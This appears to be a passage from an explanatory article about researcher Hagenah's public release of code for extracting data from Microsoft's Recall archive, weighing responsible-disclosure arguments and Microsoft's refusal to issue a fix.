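Hagenah told CSO Online that he published the source code deliberately, so that security teams and makers of attack-detection software for PCs could recognize the technique before criminals worked it out. "In my view, that gives the defensive side a valuable head start," he said. Beaumont's security software raised no alert, which suggests that defenders needed that head start.

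GeekWire reports that Hagenah has told Microsoft about some other security holes and will not release the technical details until the company has fixed them. Security researchers commonly keep a flaw quiet while the vendor works on it and feel free to discuss it once the vendor has declined to act. Hagenah has not said that he follows this practice, but it would explain why he published some findings and withheld others.

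Even Thurrott credited Hagenah with alerting Microsoft first "this time," implying that he had not done so in 2024. But TechSpot says he had reported his earlier findings too.

There is a reasonable case against releasing the code. A working tool saves attackers the effort of building one, and it helps the less skilled most, since an expert could have worked from a written description. Publishing usually does the least harm when a patch is available, but Microsoft had said it would not make one. Users who keep Recall on can do little except shorten their archive and hope their security software detects the attack. Hagenah could have described the problem publicly and given the code only to security companies, and he is not known to have explained why he chose not to.

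According to GeekWire, hackers no longer need to write such code from scratch, and malicious hackers have already written programs to steal Recall's data. The article identifies no attack or victim, but it refers readers to a technical overview by Beaumont.

Microsoft's refusal, however, left Hagenah with no date to wait for before publishing. Without the code, the public would have had to take either his word or Microsoft's, and outsiders could not easily have checked whether any later change worked. These are strong reasons to publish the finding in detail. Whether they also justified releasing a ready-made tool depends on how many defenders used their head start. No security company is known to have said that it built a detection from his code.

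### What has changed since April 2026

Microsoft is not known to have changed Recall in response to the report. When GeekWire asked that April about plans for Recall's availability, its representatives pointed to blog posts from September 2024 and April 2025, both older than Hagenah's findings.

Microsoft had doubts about Recall before Hagenah sent his report. In January 2026 Zac Bowden reported in Windows Central that the company was reviewing its AI features in Windows. Overclock3D's *We win?* quotes a passage in which his sources said Microsoft believed that Recall "in its current implementation, has failed," and was looking for ways to develop the idea further, possibly under another name. Hagenah did not send his report until March, so he cannot have caused that review.

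Project Pantheon may be one result of the dispute. Frischholz, in *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?: Microsoft arbeitet an Neuauflage der Recall-App* (2026), describes the app as a new version of Recall, but it would not fix the Recall that people already have. Microsoft reportedly plans to change Recall before offering it more widely, but those changes have no known connection to Hagenah's findings. If the wider release goes ahead without a fix, one of the two facts that Hagenah said were keeping the exposure small will no longer be true.
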